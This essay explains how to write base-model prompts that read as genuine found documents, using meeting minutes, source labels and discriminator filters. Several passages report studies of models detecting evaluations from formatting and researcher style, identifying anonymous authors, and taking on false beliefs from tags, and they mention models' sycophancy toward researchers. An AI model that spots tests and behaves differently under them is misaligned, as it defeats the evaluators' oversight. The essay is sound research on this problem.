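*base llms refuse too* warns that small edits to a prompt can change a base model's output considerably. It's hard to say how much of such a change comes from the model's inference about the source of the text. If replacing hash marks with a blank line changes the continuation, the model may have revised its estimate of who wrote the text, or it may handle one layout better. Testing several equivalent layouts would help separate the two explanations.

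Tuned models sometimes cite a prompt's formatting as a sign that they are being evaluated. Baek and colleagues compared reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, with versions that answer directly. Although the system prompt told every model that it was helping a real user, the reasoning versions said they were in an evaluation more often than the direct versions did, by 9.3% to 30.8% depending on the model. They pointed to signs such as an "unusually structured specification". The direct versions tended to explain the same signs away as features of a plausible real task. A base model continuing a document doesn't normally write out its reasoning first, so it may miss some of these signs.

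The main argument that placeholder names give a prompt away is that finished documents rarely contain them. They are among the easiest cues to remove, since the writer can replace "Person A" with a name. However, every real name, street or company brings in facts that the model may be able to check.

### The writer's own style

A prompt with its instructions deleted still shows its writer's habits, which also help a model predict the text. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate copy of the small model GPT-2 from scratch on the books of each of eight authors. Each copy predicted unseen text by its own author better than text by the others. They then used the method to confirm that R. P. Thompson wrote the fifteenth *Oz* book, which was first published under L. Frank Baum's name.

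The experiment shows that authorship carries information a pure next-word predictor can use. It doesn't show that a single model trained on everything infers who is writing. People who experiment with base models say it does and call this ability "truesight". Gwern, for example, gave GPT-4's base model a new comment followed by a date and the word "Author", and the model supplied Gwern's name. Like janus's reports about the same model, this is an anecdote about someone with an enormous amount of writing online.

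Desai and colleagues measured the ability in tuned models on a much larger scale. They showed a model a single text, with no web access and no list of candidates, and asked who had written it. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews submitted to ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. The model also gave the correct username for 69% of comments by very active Reddit users.

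Whether the model recognised an author depended heavily on how much of their writing it had been trained on. Claude Opus 5.5 named the writer of 92% of stories by authors it rated as very familiar, and none of 91 stories by unknown authors. Most people could therefore write a prompt without the model identifying them. But people who write disguised prompts are often AI researchers with years of papers, reviews and forum posts online, and these models recognise that kind of author best.

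When Fable 5.2 rated a Reddit user as very familiar, it correctly identified the author of that user's comments 88% of the time at its lowest reasoning effort and 89% at its highest. For users it rated as a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8% to 38%. This suggests that a base model that has read the same text could plausibly recognise the very familiar authors as it reads, while missing many of the others.

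Even without a name, it may be enough for the model to infer that an AI researcher wrote the text. Baek and colleagues tested a version of this idea. They listed five traits of researchers' prose: technical vocabulary, long and complex sentences, references to earlier work, rigorous detail and citation markers. They then had GPT-5 write 100 pairs of paragraphs, one in this style and one in an ordinary user's, and attached programming questions at random. The models had to classify each prompt as coming from an evaluation or from real use.

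The researchers' style raised the probability of an "evaluation" answer by 13 to 27% in every model and under every system prompt. Models answered "evaluation" least often when the system prompt told them they were deployed, but they still did so 15% to 55% of the time. Style could therefore outweigh a direct statement about the situation, which suggests that adding "this is a real document" to a forgery would achieve little.

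These figures may not apply directly to base models. In the pair of paragraphs that Baek and colleagues print, the researcher discusses cryptographic keys and the ordinary user discusses social media posts, so the topic may explain part of the difference. GPT-5 wrote both kinds of paragraph, and its version of a researcher may be a caricature. Baek and colleagues also think the models may be sycophantic toward researchers. When they trained models to be more sycophantic, the models generally became better at telling the two styles apart. A base model hasn't been trained to please anyone, so that part of the effect might disappear. But text that reads like an AI researcher's is more likely than most to come from a collection of prompts, and a base model could pick up on that without being sycophantic.

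Style is hard to disguise. A writer can cut citations and long sentences but is less likely to notice their other habits. Desai and colleagues found that having an AI rewrite a human text only partly hides the author. Even good models have difficulty imitating a particular person. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) asked six models to imitate the writers of short product reviews. Most struggled, though Gemini 3 Pro did best, and the results suggested that each model had its own favourite words and phrases. A writer who uses a model to disguise their style may therefore replace some of it with the model's.

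### Machine-written prose

Forged newspaper copy can give a prompt away if an assistant drafted it to save the time of writing it by hand, because current tuned models are very good at spotting AI-generated text. Desai and colleagues tested ten models on more than 36,000 documents. Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of the fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human-written English texts. GPT-4o, released in 2024, was correct about both the wording and the ideas for only 27% of documents in a smaller sample, whereas the best models now reach 91%.

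Mixed authorship is somewhat harder to detect. In the smaller sample, Claude Fable 5.2 detected the machine's wording in 81% of texts in which a model had written up or edited a person's ideas. In the lightest version of one dataset, the edits changed a median of only 2% of the words. When people wrote stories in their own words from a model's ideas, Fable 5.2 attributed the ideas to an AI in 98% of the stories, Opus 5.5 in 64% and Gemini 4 Argon in 30%. A forger who takes the plot from an assistant may therefore still leave a cue, even after writing every sentence by hand.

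These models had instructions to list evidence before giving a verdict, which raised GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy in identifying the source of the ideas by more than 10 percentage points when the text was AI prose expressing human ideas. A base model would have to make the same distinction without being asked and without writing anything down, so the 97% is weak evidence of how often it would succeed.

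*Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) describes UserLM-8b, a model trained from a Llama 3 base model to write the user's side of a conversation. Leading AI-text detectors had trouble catching its output. User messages are often short, which makes them harder to classify, but the result also suggests that detectors partly respond to the polished manner of assistants. A draft from a base model might therefore be less likely to give a prompt away than one from an assistant, provided it doesn't start repeating itself.

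Text the model wrote itself is the most awkward case, because a writer can't keep it out of a long output. Early studies disagreed about whether models recognise their own writing. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Panickssery and co-authors found some ability, Davidson and co-authors found no consistent ability, and Laine and co-authors found that it varied between models.

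In *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models did poorly at identifying who wrote a text. When asked whether they had written it themselves, most rarely answered yes, and most scored below the 90% that a model would get by always answering no if each of the ten had written an equal share. When they had to choose which of the ten had written it, they did little better than chance. Newer models do much better at the similar but easier task of naming the developer whose model wrote a text. Desai and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 could do this for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For texts from eight other developers, none of the models tested got more than 35% right, and the models usually mistook Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude.

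A model may also react to its own text without being able to identify it as its own. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) describes a test of this that doesn't involve asking the model anything. Five tuned models read their own and one another's responses to 20 prompts, and the researchers measured how uncertain each model was about the next token (the entropy of its predictions). Every model was less uncertain when reading its own text than when reading any other model's. In a wider comparison, the effect was essentially absent at around 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token at around 70 billion. A drop of that size reduces the effective number of choices for the next token by roughly 10 to 33%.

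This is more relevant to a predictor, because entropy is a property of the prediction itself. But it doesn't prove that the model has identified the author. A model's own text tends to consist of words the model finds likely, so its predictions may just be more confident there. All the models in the comparison were also tuned, so the effect could be weaker in a base model.

The table lists the cues roughly from the easiest to remove to the hardest, for someone with access to a base model.

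| Cue | Evidence | Ease of removal |
|---|---|---|
| Role labels and chat tokens | Liu and colleagues: a User/Assistant template made Llama and DeepSeek base models answer more often. Maczan: in tuned models, the template raised AI disclaimers from 36% to 53%. | Very easy with a base model, usually impossible in a chat product |
| Delimiters, output specifications, placeholder names | Baek and colleagues: reasoning models cited an unusually structured specification. Mostly argument for placeholders. | Easy, though real names bring in facts the model can check |
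| Contradictions between date and content | Hubinger and colleagues: GPT-3.5 missed odd-year midterms and July snow. | Moderate, with careful fact-checking |
| Requests that serve the asker | Hubinger and colleagues: a title promising a full solution led to an essay saying there was none. | Moderate if a suitable genre exists, otherwise hard |
| Machine-written prose | Desai and colleagues: Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of fully AI-generated texts. | Easy to avoid in the prompt by using human text, hard to disguise, and unavoidable in long outputs |
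| The writer's style | Baek and colleagues: researchers' style raised "evaluation" answers by 13 to 27%. Desai and colleagues: Fable 5.2 named 55% of anonymous reviewers. | Hard, especially for people with a lot of writing online |
| Dates after the training data ends | Hubinger and colleagues: GPT-3.5 often rejected articles dated after 2022. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*: Gemini 3 Pro took real 2026 news for a simulation. | Impossible if the document has to come from the future |

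## How do people write prompts that look like found documents?

To get a base model to list the main objections to an irrigation plan, a writer has to think of a document in which somebody would have recorded them, then write that document up to the point where the objections begin. Removing the cues that mark a prompt, such as a word limit or hash marks around the plan, isn't enough, because "List the main objections to this irrigation plan" is still an order addressed to nobody in particular.

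The writer chooses a genre, decides on a venue, date and author, adds the routine text that would surround the interesting part, keeps to the genre's register, and stops where the answer would begin. Because continuations vary a lot, the writer then generates several and discards those that have drifted into another kind of text.

### Ruling out the other continuations

GPT-3's early users worked out much of this in 2020 and shared it on blogs and social media. For example, in *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality*, Arram Sabeti (2020) ran four slightly different prompts for the beginning of a story five times each to show how much the quality could vary. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) made an early attempt to turn such tips into a method. They credit Gwern with the most comprehensive survey of GPT-3's abilities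 and with writing extensively about how to prompt it.

The basic advice is to look for a prompt that a human would complete in the way the user wants. But GPT-3's prediction covers all the ways anybody might continue the text, and people with many different purposes could plausibly continue a vague prompt. So the prompt should make unwanted continuations implausible as well as allow the wanted one.

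Reynolds and McDonell give the example of "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence. GPT-3's most common mistake was to write another French sentence, which is reasonable because people often want more than one sentence translated. Starting a new line after the French makes a translation more likely. Asking for a translation of "this French sentence" helps further, as does putting the sentence in quotation marks, though a quoted passage can contain other quotations. Reynolds and McDonell prefer to put "French:" before the sentence and "English:" on the next line, which leaves nothing to write but the translation.

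Reynolds and McDonell prefer a familiar situation to a list of instructions. Suppose someone wants GPT-3 to explain a subject simply and thoroughly and to point out their mistakes. If the prompt states those instructions directly, the model might produce a comic dialogue in which one speaker is always wrong and the other grows more and more exasperated. Reynolds and McDonell would instead write a conversation between a teacher and a student, where readers already expect patience and correction. They base this advice on experience and offer no measurements for it.

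### From an instruction to a set of minutes

Suppose the user starts with this:

> List the main objections to this irrigation plan. Give at least five, most serious first, in under 200 words. PLAN: Organisation A will replace its open channels with buried pipe over two winters and charge farmers by volume instead of by area. The plan will cost £410,000, with 40% coming from a grant.

A hasty rewrite would put "Minutes" at the top and have the chair ask for the five main objections, most serious first. That only moves the query into somebody's mouth. In a better version, the objections come up because the meeting has reached the point where people would make them:

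> MARRAM FEN WATER USERS' ASSOCIATION
>
> Minutes of the ordinary meeting, Methodist schoolroom, Thursday 14 March 2019, 7.30 pm
>
> Present: Mrs J. Tasker (chair), R. Pell, D. Pell, A. Wray, M. Cobbold, G. Stannard, Miss S. Leake (clerk). Apologies from T. Brand.
>
> 1. The meeting approved the minutes of 10 January after correcting Mr Brand's acreage to 61.
>
> 2. Matters arising. Mr R. Pell has replaced the hasp on the pump-house door. Miss Leake has written to the insurers again and has had no answer.
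>
> 3. Pipeline. Mr Wray went through the scheme sent out with the agenda: buried pipe in place of the open channels as far as Cross Drove, two winters' work, and a meter on each holding so that we pay by volume and not by the acre. He put the cost at £410,000 and hopes for a grant of 40 per cent. Discussion went on until ten. Mr Stannard said that

The table matches the changes to the cues they remove.

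| In the instruction | In the minutes | Cue removed |
|---|---|---|
| An order to list objections | Members debating a scheme they may have to pay for | A request that serves only the asker |
| "At least five", a ranking, a word limit | Nothing, since the length of ordinary minutes sets the scale | Output specifications |
| The plan, pasted in after a label in capitals | A summary for people who already have the papers | A delimiter, and background written for an outsider |
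| "Organisation A" | A named association and named members | A placeholder |
| No date or place | An evening in March 2019 in a village schoolroom | Text with no apparent source |
| A complete request, with the reply to follow | A sentence that breaks off in the middle | An invitation to answer |

The date is early enough for the training data to cover the period, and 14 March 2019 really was a Thursday. The association is invented, but small associations leave so little trace online that its absence from the training data shouldn't make the document look fake. A real association would be more convincing only if the writer got the details about its members and drains right.

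The writer can also leave out details they might get wrong. The minutes, for example, don't name the body that might award the grant. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a predictor should fill such a gap with whatever is most plausible. But they warn that if a document lacks precisely the details that are hard to fake, the gaps may themselves be evidence that it is a prompt.

The hasp and the insurers help because they have nothing to do with irrigation, so somebody writing a query would have no reason to mention them. A few such details are enough, because an odd or vivid detail suggests fiction, where a broken lock on the pump house would matter later in the story.

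The prompt ends with "Mr Stannard said that", so the model has to continue with something he said. If the prompt stopped after "until ten", the next sentence could record that the members approved the scheme, or move on to any other business. Mr Stannard could still speak in favour. The writer could rule that out by adding that he couldn't support the scheme as it stood, but then Mr Stannard's opposition would come from the writer, and the continuation couldn't show how popular the plan was likely to be.

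The choice of genre also affects which objections the model produces. Minutes contain the objections that members were willing to raise in front of their neighbours and that the clerk thought worth recording. They might cover the cost of the meters and the mess at planting time, but leave out the suspicion that Mr Wray's own land would benefit most, which a forum thread would probably include. For technical objections, the writer could use a referee's report on a paper about the scheme that breaks off at "My main reservation concerns the leakage figures, which". Each of these documents would contain only some of the objections, so the writer has to decide whose objections they want.

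If the user would rather know how the plan turned out, they can add a second, later document. Hubinger and colleagues suggest conditioning on a researcher starting a project and then asking for an observation from a year later, so the model has to predict what happened in between. Here, the user could finish the March minutes, add the heading for minutes from two years later, and stop at the item on the pipeline.

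### Drawing several continuations

A single continuation is one draw from the model's prediction. If 14 of 20 continuations mention the cost of the meters and one mentions eels, the user has a rough estimate of how often each would come up in such minutes. This requires random sampling, because setting the temperature to zero gives only one continuation. Hubinger and colleagues also found that the GPT-3 base model davinci produced a lot of repetition and memorised text at that setting.

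Reynolds and McDonell warn that the text can go off course whenever a model's output becomes part of its own prompt. They suggest alternating short generated passages with fixed ones. In the example, the model could finish Mr Stannard's remark, and the writer could then add "Mr Cobbold replied that" and let the model continue. To decide when to insert a fixed passage, they used GPT-3 to calculate the passage's probability after each generated token, and inserted it when that probability peaked. In the minutes, a peak in the probability of "4. Any other business" would suggest that the discussion had reached a natural end.

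Some continuations will turn into a story, start a new document or loop. Before reading any continuations, the writer should set rules for discarding them based on their form. If the writer also discards objections that seem silly, the remaining continuations are no longer a fair sample of what the model predicted.

Discarding bad continuations works less well than it seems to. Suppose 30 of 100 continuations come from a machine context, and the writer catches 24 of them but also throws out 7 of the 70 good ones. Six of the remaining 69, or about 9%, still come from a machine context. Those six are also the hardest to spot, because they look like minutes. One of them might give Mr Stannard five tidy, well-balanced objections, with the most serious first.

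Writers can also check the prompt itself before sampling, if the software shows the probability the model gave to each token. The usual summary is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

N is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 20 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. A sudden run of improbable tokens can reveal a typing error or a phrase no clerk would use. But low perplexity isn't a sign of a good disguise. Real minutes are full of surnames and sums of money that nobody could predict, while an assistant's stock greeting is highly predictable. The odds that a text is natural depend on how probable it is as a natural document compared with a machine context, and perplexity combines these two probabilities into one number.

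### Measuring the effect of wording

Reynolds and McDonell tested their advice on one task, translating French into English, with two smaller GPT-3 models called Babbage and Curie. One prompt reproduced the format OpenAI had used when it first reported GPT-3's results, another used the layout with language names and colons, and a third said that a masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one.

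| Prompt | Solved examples included | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| OpenAI's format | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Language names and colons | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Language names and colons | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Language names and colons | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Masterful translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

Without any solved examples, both new prompts beat OpenAI's format by wide margins. On Curie, they beat even the ten-example version of OpenAI's format. On Babbage, only the masterful translator prompt did.

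Adding one solved example to the colon layout lowered its scores. Reynolds and McDonell read the output and found that GPT-3 was treating the example as an earlier part of the same narrative, so content from the example appeared in the translation. A person who found two French sentences one above the other might make the same assumption. With ten examples the scores recovered, presumably because ten unrelated sentences don't look like a story.

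The failures reveal more than the average scores. With OpenAI's format and no examples, GPT-3 often didn't attempt a translation. Instead it wrote another French sentence, or a row of blanks or underscores. The underscores suggest that it was continuing a worksheet for students to fill in. Reynolds and McDonell recommend that benchmarks report scores both with and without such failures. A prompt writer can use the failures to see which kind of document the model has inferred.

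The experiment supports ruling out alternatives more than it supports sounding natural. On Curie, two labels and a colon, which are hardly natural prose, did as well as the sentence about the translator. Reynolds and McDonell report that most of the worst prompts without examples in OpenAI's original tests were easy to improve by making them more like something a person would write, but they give no figures. OpenAI's published scores with 64 examples, 36.4 and 38.3, were higher than any in the table. Budget and time limited the study to one task.

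A prompt can improve a translation just by making the task clear, so the higher scores don't show that GPT-3 treated the better prompts as real documents.

GPT-3 was a base model, so these results don't need the usual extrapolation from tuned models. But they are over five years old, and training data has changed since. The Qwen2.5 base models in Liu and colleagues' experiment answered every math question posed without a disguise, so a found document may now help less with questions that have one correct answer. The benefit should last longer where an assistant and a person would write different things, as they would about Mr Wray's land.

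### An assistant made from a document

In December 2021, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that they had used a long invented document to turn a base model into an assistant. The document contained 14 fictional conversations, 4,600 words in all, between people and an AI that is always polite, helpful and accurate. The user's message followed these conversations, and the model continued with the AI's reply. The software ended the reply when the model went on to write the label for the person's next turn. Two of the researchers wrote the prompt without much planning, before the team had built any tests they could have tailored it to.

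None of the conversations in the prompt showed the AI refusing a dangerous request, but models given the prompt often avoided harmful behaviour anyway. The team also had models of different sizes continue 1,000 text fragments, half of them toxic, and measured the toxicity of the results. Larger models wrote more toxic text without the prompt. Adding it reduced toxicity, and on the toxic fragments the reduction was greater in larger models. The prompt seemed to confuse the smaller models. In versions further trained on code, it made the smaller models worse at programming but improved those with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters.

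This is better evidence than the translation scores that a base model can infer what sort of character a document contains and extend it to situations the document doesn't cover. It is weaker evidence on whether the document format is needed, because Askell and colleagues didn't try a plain instruction to be polite and helpful. Most of their tests compared the full prompt with no prompt. In the human comparisons, they used a version with a single conversation, which seemed to do worse than all 14.

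They also found that layout could matter more than any of this. On Lambada, a test in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, changes in formatting altered the scores much more than the 4,600-word prompt did. Rephrasing seemed to matter less. The team wrote several versions of the same test question but stopped because the differences rarely affected large models. A writer with limited time might therefore do better to copy the layout of real minutes exactly than to polish the sentences.

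A later criticism of the prompt is that its main character didn't exist. A model given forged minutes can fill in whatever they leave out by drawing on the many minutes by real clerks in its training data. But in 2021 there were no transcripts of a capable, honest, general-purpose AI assistant, only science fiction and clumsy chatbots. The researchers wrote the AI's lines themselves, so the model could infer from the text only that people were imagining such an assistant. For anything the 14 conversations didn't cover, it had to fill in the character from what people expected a machine like that to say.

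Askell and colleagues wanted a model that was honest about its own abilities, and they worried that a prompt would produce only a facade of honesty copied from the training data. For example, an assistant might imply that it can book a flight because the character in the document could, even though the model can't. They also suspected that prompting could only recombine what was in the training data, and so would never lead a model to exceed the performance found there.

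The criticism suggests checking any found document by asking whether the writer could find ten real ones like it. Meeting minutes pass this check easily, unlike a transcript of an interview with an all-knowing expert.

A dialogue with an AI assistant would pass as a found document today because many real AI assistants now exist. This is unhelpful, though, because a document laid out like the 2021 prompt has become one of the clearest signs of a machine context.

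Long documents also take up room in the context window. In English, 4,600 words is usually about 6,000 tokens, or roughly three quarters of the 8,192 that Askell and colleagues' models could process at once. Trinity-Large-TrueBase has the same limit. Training the model on the document instead would save space, but it has a different effect. If a prompt contains the numbers from 1 to 63, the model will predict 64 next. A model trained on that list won't predict 64 at the start of a new text, although it will pick up the pattern quickly once the text contains a few numbers in order.

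Askell and colleagues therefore used what they call context distillation. They trained a copy of the model to predict, without the prompt, what the original predicted with it. The copy's training minimised the divergence

KL(p₀(X|C) ‖ p(X))

where C is the prompt, X is other text, p₀ is the original model and p is the copy. People who compared the two preferred the model with the real prompt about 53% of the time, so the copy lost a little. Distillation would be a lot of effort for one set of minutes. It might be worthwhile for somebody who wanted to ask about the Marram Fen association every week and had years of its minutes to condition on.

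### Claims in a title

A few words can partly replace a long document in a prompt. When Hubinger and colleagues added "ARC Technical Report" to their title, the model's new text included a promise of "a set of principles and strategies". But the passage they print is only an introduction and contains none of those principles. A title is only a claim about a document's contents, so a respected institute's name can make the writing more confident without making it more accurate.

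Surrounding a document with other documents can help it look genuine. For their imaginary alignment textbook, Hubinger and colleagues suggest showing that it was online on several days and didn't first appear on 1 April. They also suggest adding detailed technical analyses by other people, reports in reliable newspapers, and endorsements with cryptographic signatures. These additions would make it much less plausible that the textbook was a joke or a parody, but they couldn't supply a solution that the model was unable to work out.

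Reynolds and McDonell give an example in which the claim of expertise is part of a story. The narrator asks an "Expert Generator" how to align advanced AI. The machine finds the person best qualified to answer a question, alive or dead, real or fictional. The screen shows Elon Musk's name, which surprises the narrator, who expected a philosopher or a computer scientist. A predictor only has to produce a name that suits the story, which need not be the name of the best expert. A magical machine that answers questions is also a poor disguise for a query to a language model.

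It is easier to tell whether a model's confident continuation is accurate when the real outcome is known. Before relying on the Marram Fen minutes, the writer could find a real association that debated a similar pipeline after the model's training data ended, and write a fake opening for its minutes based on the papers sent out before the meeting. They could then have the model continue the minutes 20 times and compare the objections it produces with the ones the clerk recorded.

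## Can source labels or a screening model make the disguise more convincing?

A newspaper's name at the top of a forged article is weak evidence that the article is real, because the same name appears above parodies, school exercises and other people's prompts. Hubinger and colleagues propose two ways to make the disguise more convincing. A developer could train the predictor on text labelled with its true source, so that a label in a prompt would carry more weight than a typed name. Or the person writing prompts could train a second model to tell prompts from real text, and use only the prompts it classifies as real.

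### Labels that are always true

In the labelling scheme, the developer labels every training document with its web address and date, enclosed in special marker tokens. The developer puts the label at a random point in the text, with the address and date in random order. Hubinger and colleagues credit this design to McDonell and Reynolds. With a model trained this way, a user who wants next year's coverage of a flood can label a forged article with a trusted newspaper's address and a date next year.

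Because a label can appear anywhere, the model also learns to predict labels from the text before them. A user can paste in a draft prompt, add the opening marker and see which address and date the model predicts. If the developer had also labelled the machine-written text in the corpus, the predicted label might show how strongly the draft suggested a machine context. Hubinger and colleagues list this as an open question. In a simpler experiment, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, put labels at the end of documents and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to predict them. Some kinds of label sped up learning, though web addresses hardly did. Their aim was faster training, so the result gives little evidence about whether a predicted label reveals how the model interprets a prompt.

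The labels have to be accurate throughout training because the model learns how reliable they are. Suppose 1% of the training documents with a newspaper's label were really prompts. The label alone would then give odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a real article. A leftover "[COMPANY NAME]", which multiplied the odds of a machine context by 500 in the earlier example, would change those odds to about 5 to 1 against. If only one labelled document in 100,000 were a prompt, the odds after the same slip would still be about 200 to 1 in favour.

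Models seem to learn which labels mark reliable text. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on statements that linked made-up aliases to famous people. Each statement began with one of two random strings, one marking statements that agreed with the rest of the data and the other marking statements that contradicted it. In later training on new statements, the model learned more from those with the reliable string. The gap widened as the strings more consistently indicated which statements were reliable. The effect was small, and it concerns what a model learns in further training, not how it reads a prompt.

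The user's label is false. Hubinger and colleagues think this should be fine if the model has learned to predict only its training data, where labels are always accurate. But a model might instead learn to predict any text that resembles its training data, including users' prompts. It might also have learned that people put false labels on prompts. Researchers have published papers about prompting with invented addresses, and a new model's training data may well include them.

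### Labels and better answers

Steering a model with source labels is older than the proposal. In 2019, Keskar and co-authors trained CTRL on documents that began with "control codes", such as the site or Reddit community a text came from. A user could then choose a code to get text in that style.

*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why source labels should work, using a corpus drawn only from Wikipedia and Reddit. A label gives the model the source, which it would otherwise have to infer from the text so far. Without one, a few sentences that sound like Reddit can push the model into writing like Reddit.

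That argument assumes that the model accepts the label completely, which is hard to guarantee when the label is just more text. Castillo and colleagues therefore built a 3-billion-parameter model that receives control signals through a separate channel that the text cannot alter. This steering withstood prompts optimised to counteract it, while steering by prompt on comparable models did not. However, they tested the model after instruction tuning, and its signals describe the content of the coming text, not its source.

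The main modern test of source labels is *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters on documents that each began with their web domain. They left these labels out for the last 10% of training so that the models would also work without them. After 160 billion tokens, the 1.6-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7 on ten question-answering and reasoning tasks, compared with 55.7 for ordinary training. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7.

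Putting a source address in the prompt had a separate effect on the labelled model. On a test of common-sense questions without solved examples, it scored 54.7 with no address, 53.6 with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, and 60.9 with the address of a trivia site. It also generated much less toxic text under Wikipedia's address. The ordinary model's average rose by only 0.1 when the researchers gave each of the ten tasks a suitable address. Typing an address at the top of the prompt is therefore unlikely to help a standard base model much, although Wikipedia's address did make the ordinary model's text less toxic too.

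Source labels can help even if the model doesn't treat the text as really coming from the site. Many of the addresses chosen for the tasks, such as factquizmaster.com, didn't exist, yet they still raised the labelled model's average to 57.2. Replacing every address with a random string during training worked just as well as using the real ones. Gao and colleagues conclude that labels help mainly by grouping documents. A model can learn that a trivia site's address goes with correct answers without assessing whether a particular page is genuine.

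Later studies found narrower benefits. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Full web addresses raised the average on nine tasks from 46.7 to 47.8 when the prompt included five solved examples. With no examples, the gain was only 0.2 points. The researchers couldn't reproduce the benefit of Gao and colleagues' training method, possibly because the two studies used different data and scoring systems.

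The length of the prompt may explain part of this. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained small models on sequences from artificial grammars, with labels showing which of 32 rule combinations had produced each sequence. They then gave the models the beginnings of unlabelled sequences and counted how often the completed sequence was grammatical.

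| Tokens in the prompt | Trained without labels | Trained with full labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 83% |
| 50 | 83% | 82% |

The models trained with labels became worse at working out the source themselves, at least from a short text. They came to depend on labels even though half of their training sequences had none. This suggests that anyone giving a found document to a labelled model should always include a label, especially when the document is short. The dependence might also make such a model slower to notice cues that contradict the label, but the experiment didn't test that.

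Users can also exaggerate a label's effect. Fan and colleagues compared the model's predictions with and without the label and moved further in the direction of the difference:

score = score without label + γ × (score with label − score without label)

The scores are the model's raw preferences for each possible next token. Setting γ to 1 gives the ordinary labelled prediction, and higher values strengthen the label. The paper warns that the result at higher values is no longer a faithful probability distribution. That may not matter to someone who only wants text in a certain style, but it rules out using the method to estimate how often an objection would come up in the Marram Fen minutes.

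### Labels and belief

Those experiments measure the quality of the output, but a forecaster needs a label to change what the model predicts about the world. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested something closer to this in *MAPLE*. They gave their models news articles labelled with address, country and continent. They then asked 1,700 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes the census, and changed only the label. They counted how often the model's preferred answer switched with the label and was right both times.

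The labelled model with 3 billion parameters switched for 24.1% of the pairs and failed on the other three quarters or so. A model trained without labels switched for 21.4% when given the same labels in its prompt, so most of the effect came from having the country's name in the prompt. Training on labels added 2.8 percentage points, up from 1.7 in a model with 1 billion parameters.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to measure belief. They trained Qwen3-8B, a tuned model, on synthetic documents, each preceded by a tag stating one fact that the document took for granted. Most of the facts were false, such as that Jupiter's Great Red Spot had disappeared in 2026. They then put new false facts in the tag and asked simple questions about them. The original model acted on the fact without mentioning the tag in 9% of its answers. This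 rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

The tag worked even though it usually contradicted reality, because it always agreed with the document that followed. An "honest" source label therefore has to match the text it is attached to, even if that text is wrong. Sutradhar and Roger added some documents with true facts so that the tag wouldn't become a sign of falsehood.

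The model also abandoned the false belief more often than models trained separately on each false fact when a user told it twice that it was wrong. It did worst on events after its training data ended, where it tended to attribute the fact to the prompt. This is a problem for forecasting, because a forged article from next year describes such events.

Sutradhar and Roger also tried using the tag to influence whether a model treated a scenario as an evaluation. In these early trials, the tag did not clearly work better than putting the same words in the system prompt or editing the scenario. Of all these experiments, these trials come closest to testing a disguise, but none of the experiments measures whether a predictor treats a labelled prompt as a genuine document. The studies that labelled documents with web addresses or countries did test pretrained predictors, so their main results don't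 have to be extrapolated from tuned models, but the largest of those predictors had 8 billion parameters.

### A screening model

The second aid needs no change to the predictor's training. Hubinger and colleagues give only the basic idea, which is to train a discriminator (a model that judges whether a text is real) and filter prompts with it. A working version might go like this:

1. Collect real documents of the chosen genre and prompts written to imitate them, matched for topic, length and date.
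2. Train the discriminator on equal numbers of each, so that its output D(x) estimates the probability that text x is real. Keep some real documents aside.
3. Set the threshold at a score that 90% of those reserved documents exceed.
4. Write many candidate prompts and delete those that score below the threshold.
5. Choose one of the survivors at random and give it to the predictor.

With equal numbers of each kind, a perfect discriminator gives the likelihood ratio directly:

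D(x) / (1 − D(x)) = P(x | natural) / P(x | machine)

The predictor will make its own estimate of whether a document is real, and Hubinger and colleagues say the filter works only if the discriminator is accurate and at least as good as the predictor at telling prompts from real documents. If the discriminator has learned to detect placeholders and numbered instructions but not an AI researcher's writing style, every prompt that passes may still read as if an AI researcher wrote it.

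A copy of the predictor, fine-tuned as a classifier, is a natural choice for the screening model because it starts with the same knowledge. It still needs good forgeries to train on, or it will only learn to catch bad ones. Desai and colleagues found that the strongest tuned models are excellent at spotting machine-written prose, but spotting a disguised prompt is a different task. A prompt typed by hand is human writing, so a detector of machine-written prose would pass it.

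A strict discriminator could also discard forgeries that would have worked, if models are influenced by text they can tell is fake. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes models trained on false documents that openly said they were synthetic and meant to deceive. The models easily recognised this when asked, but the training still shifted their beliefs. Something similar may happen with prompts.

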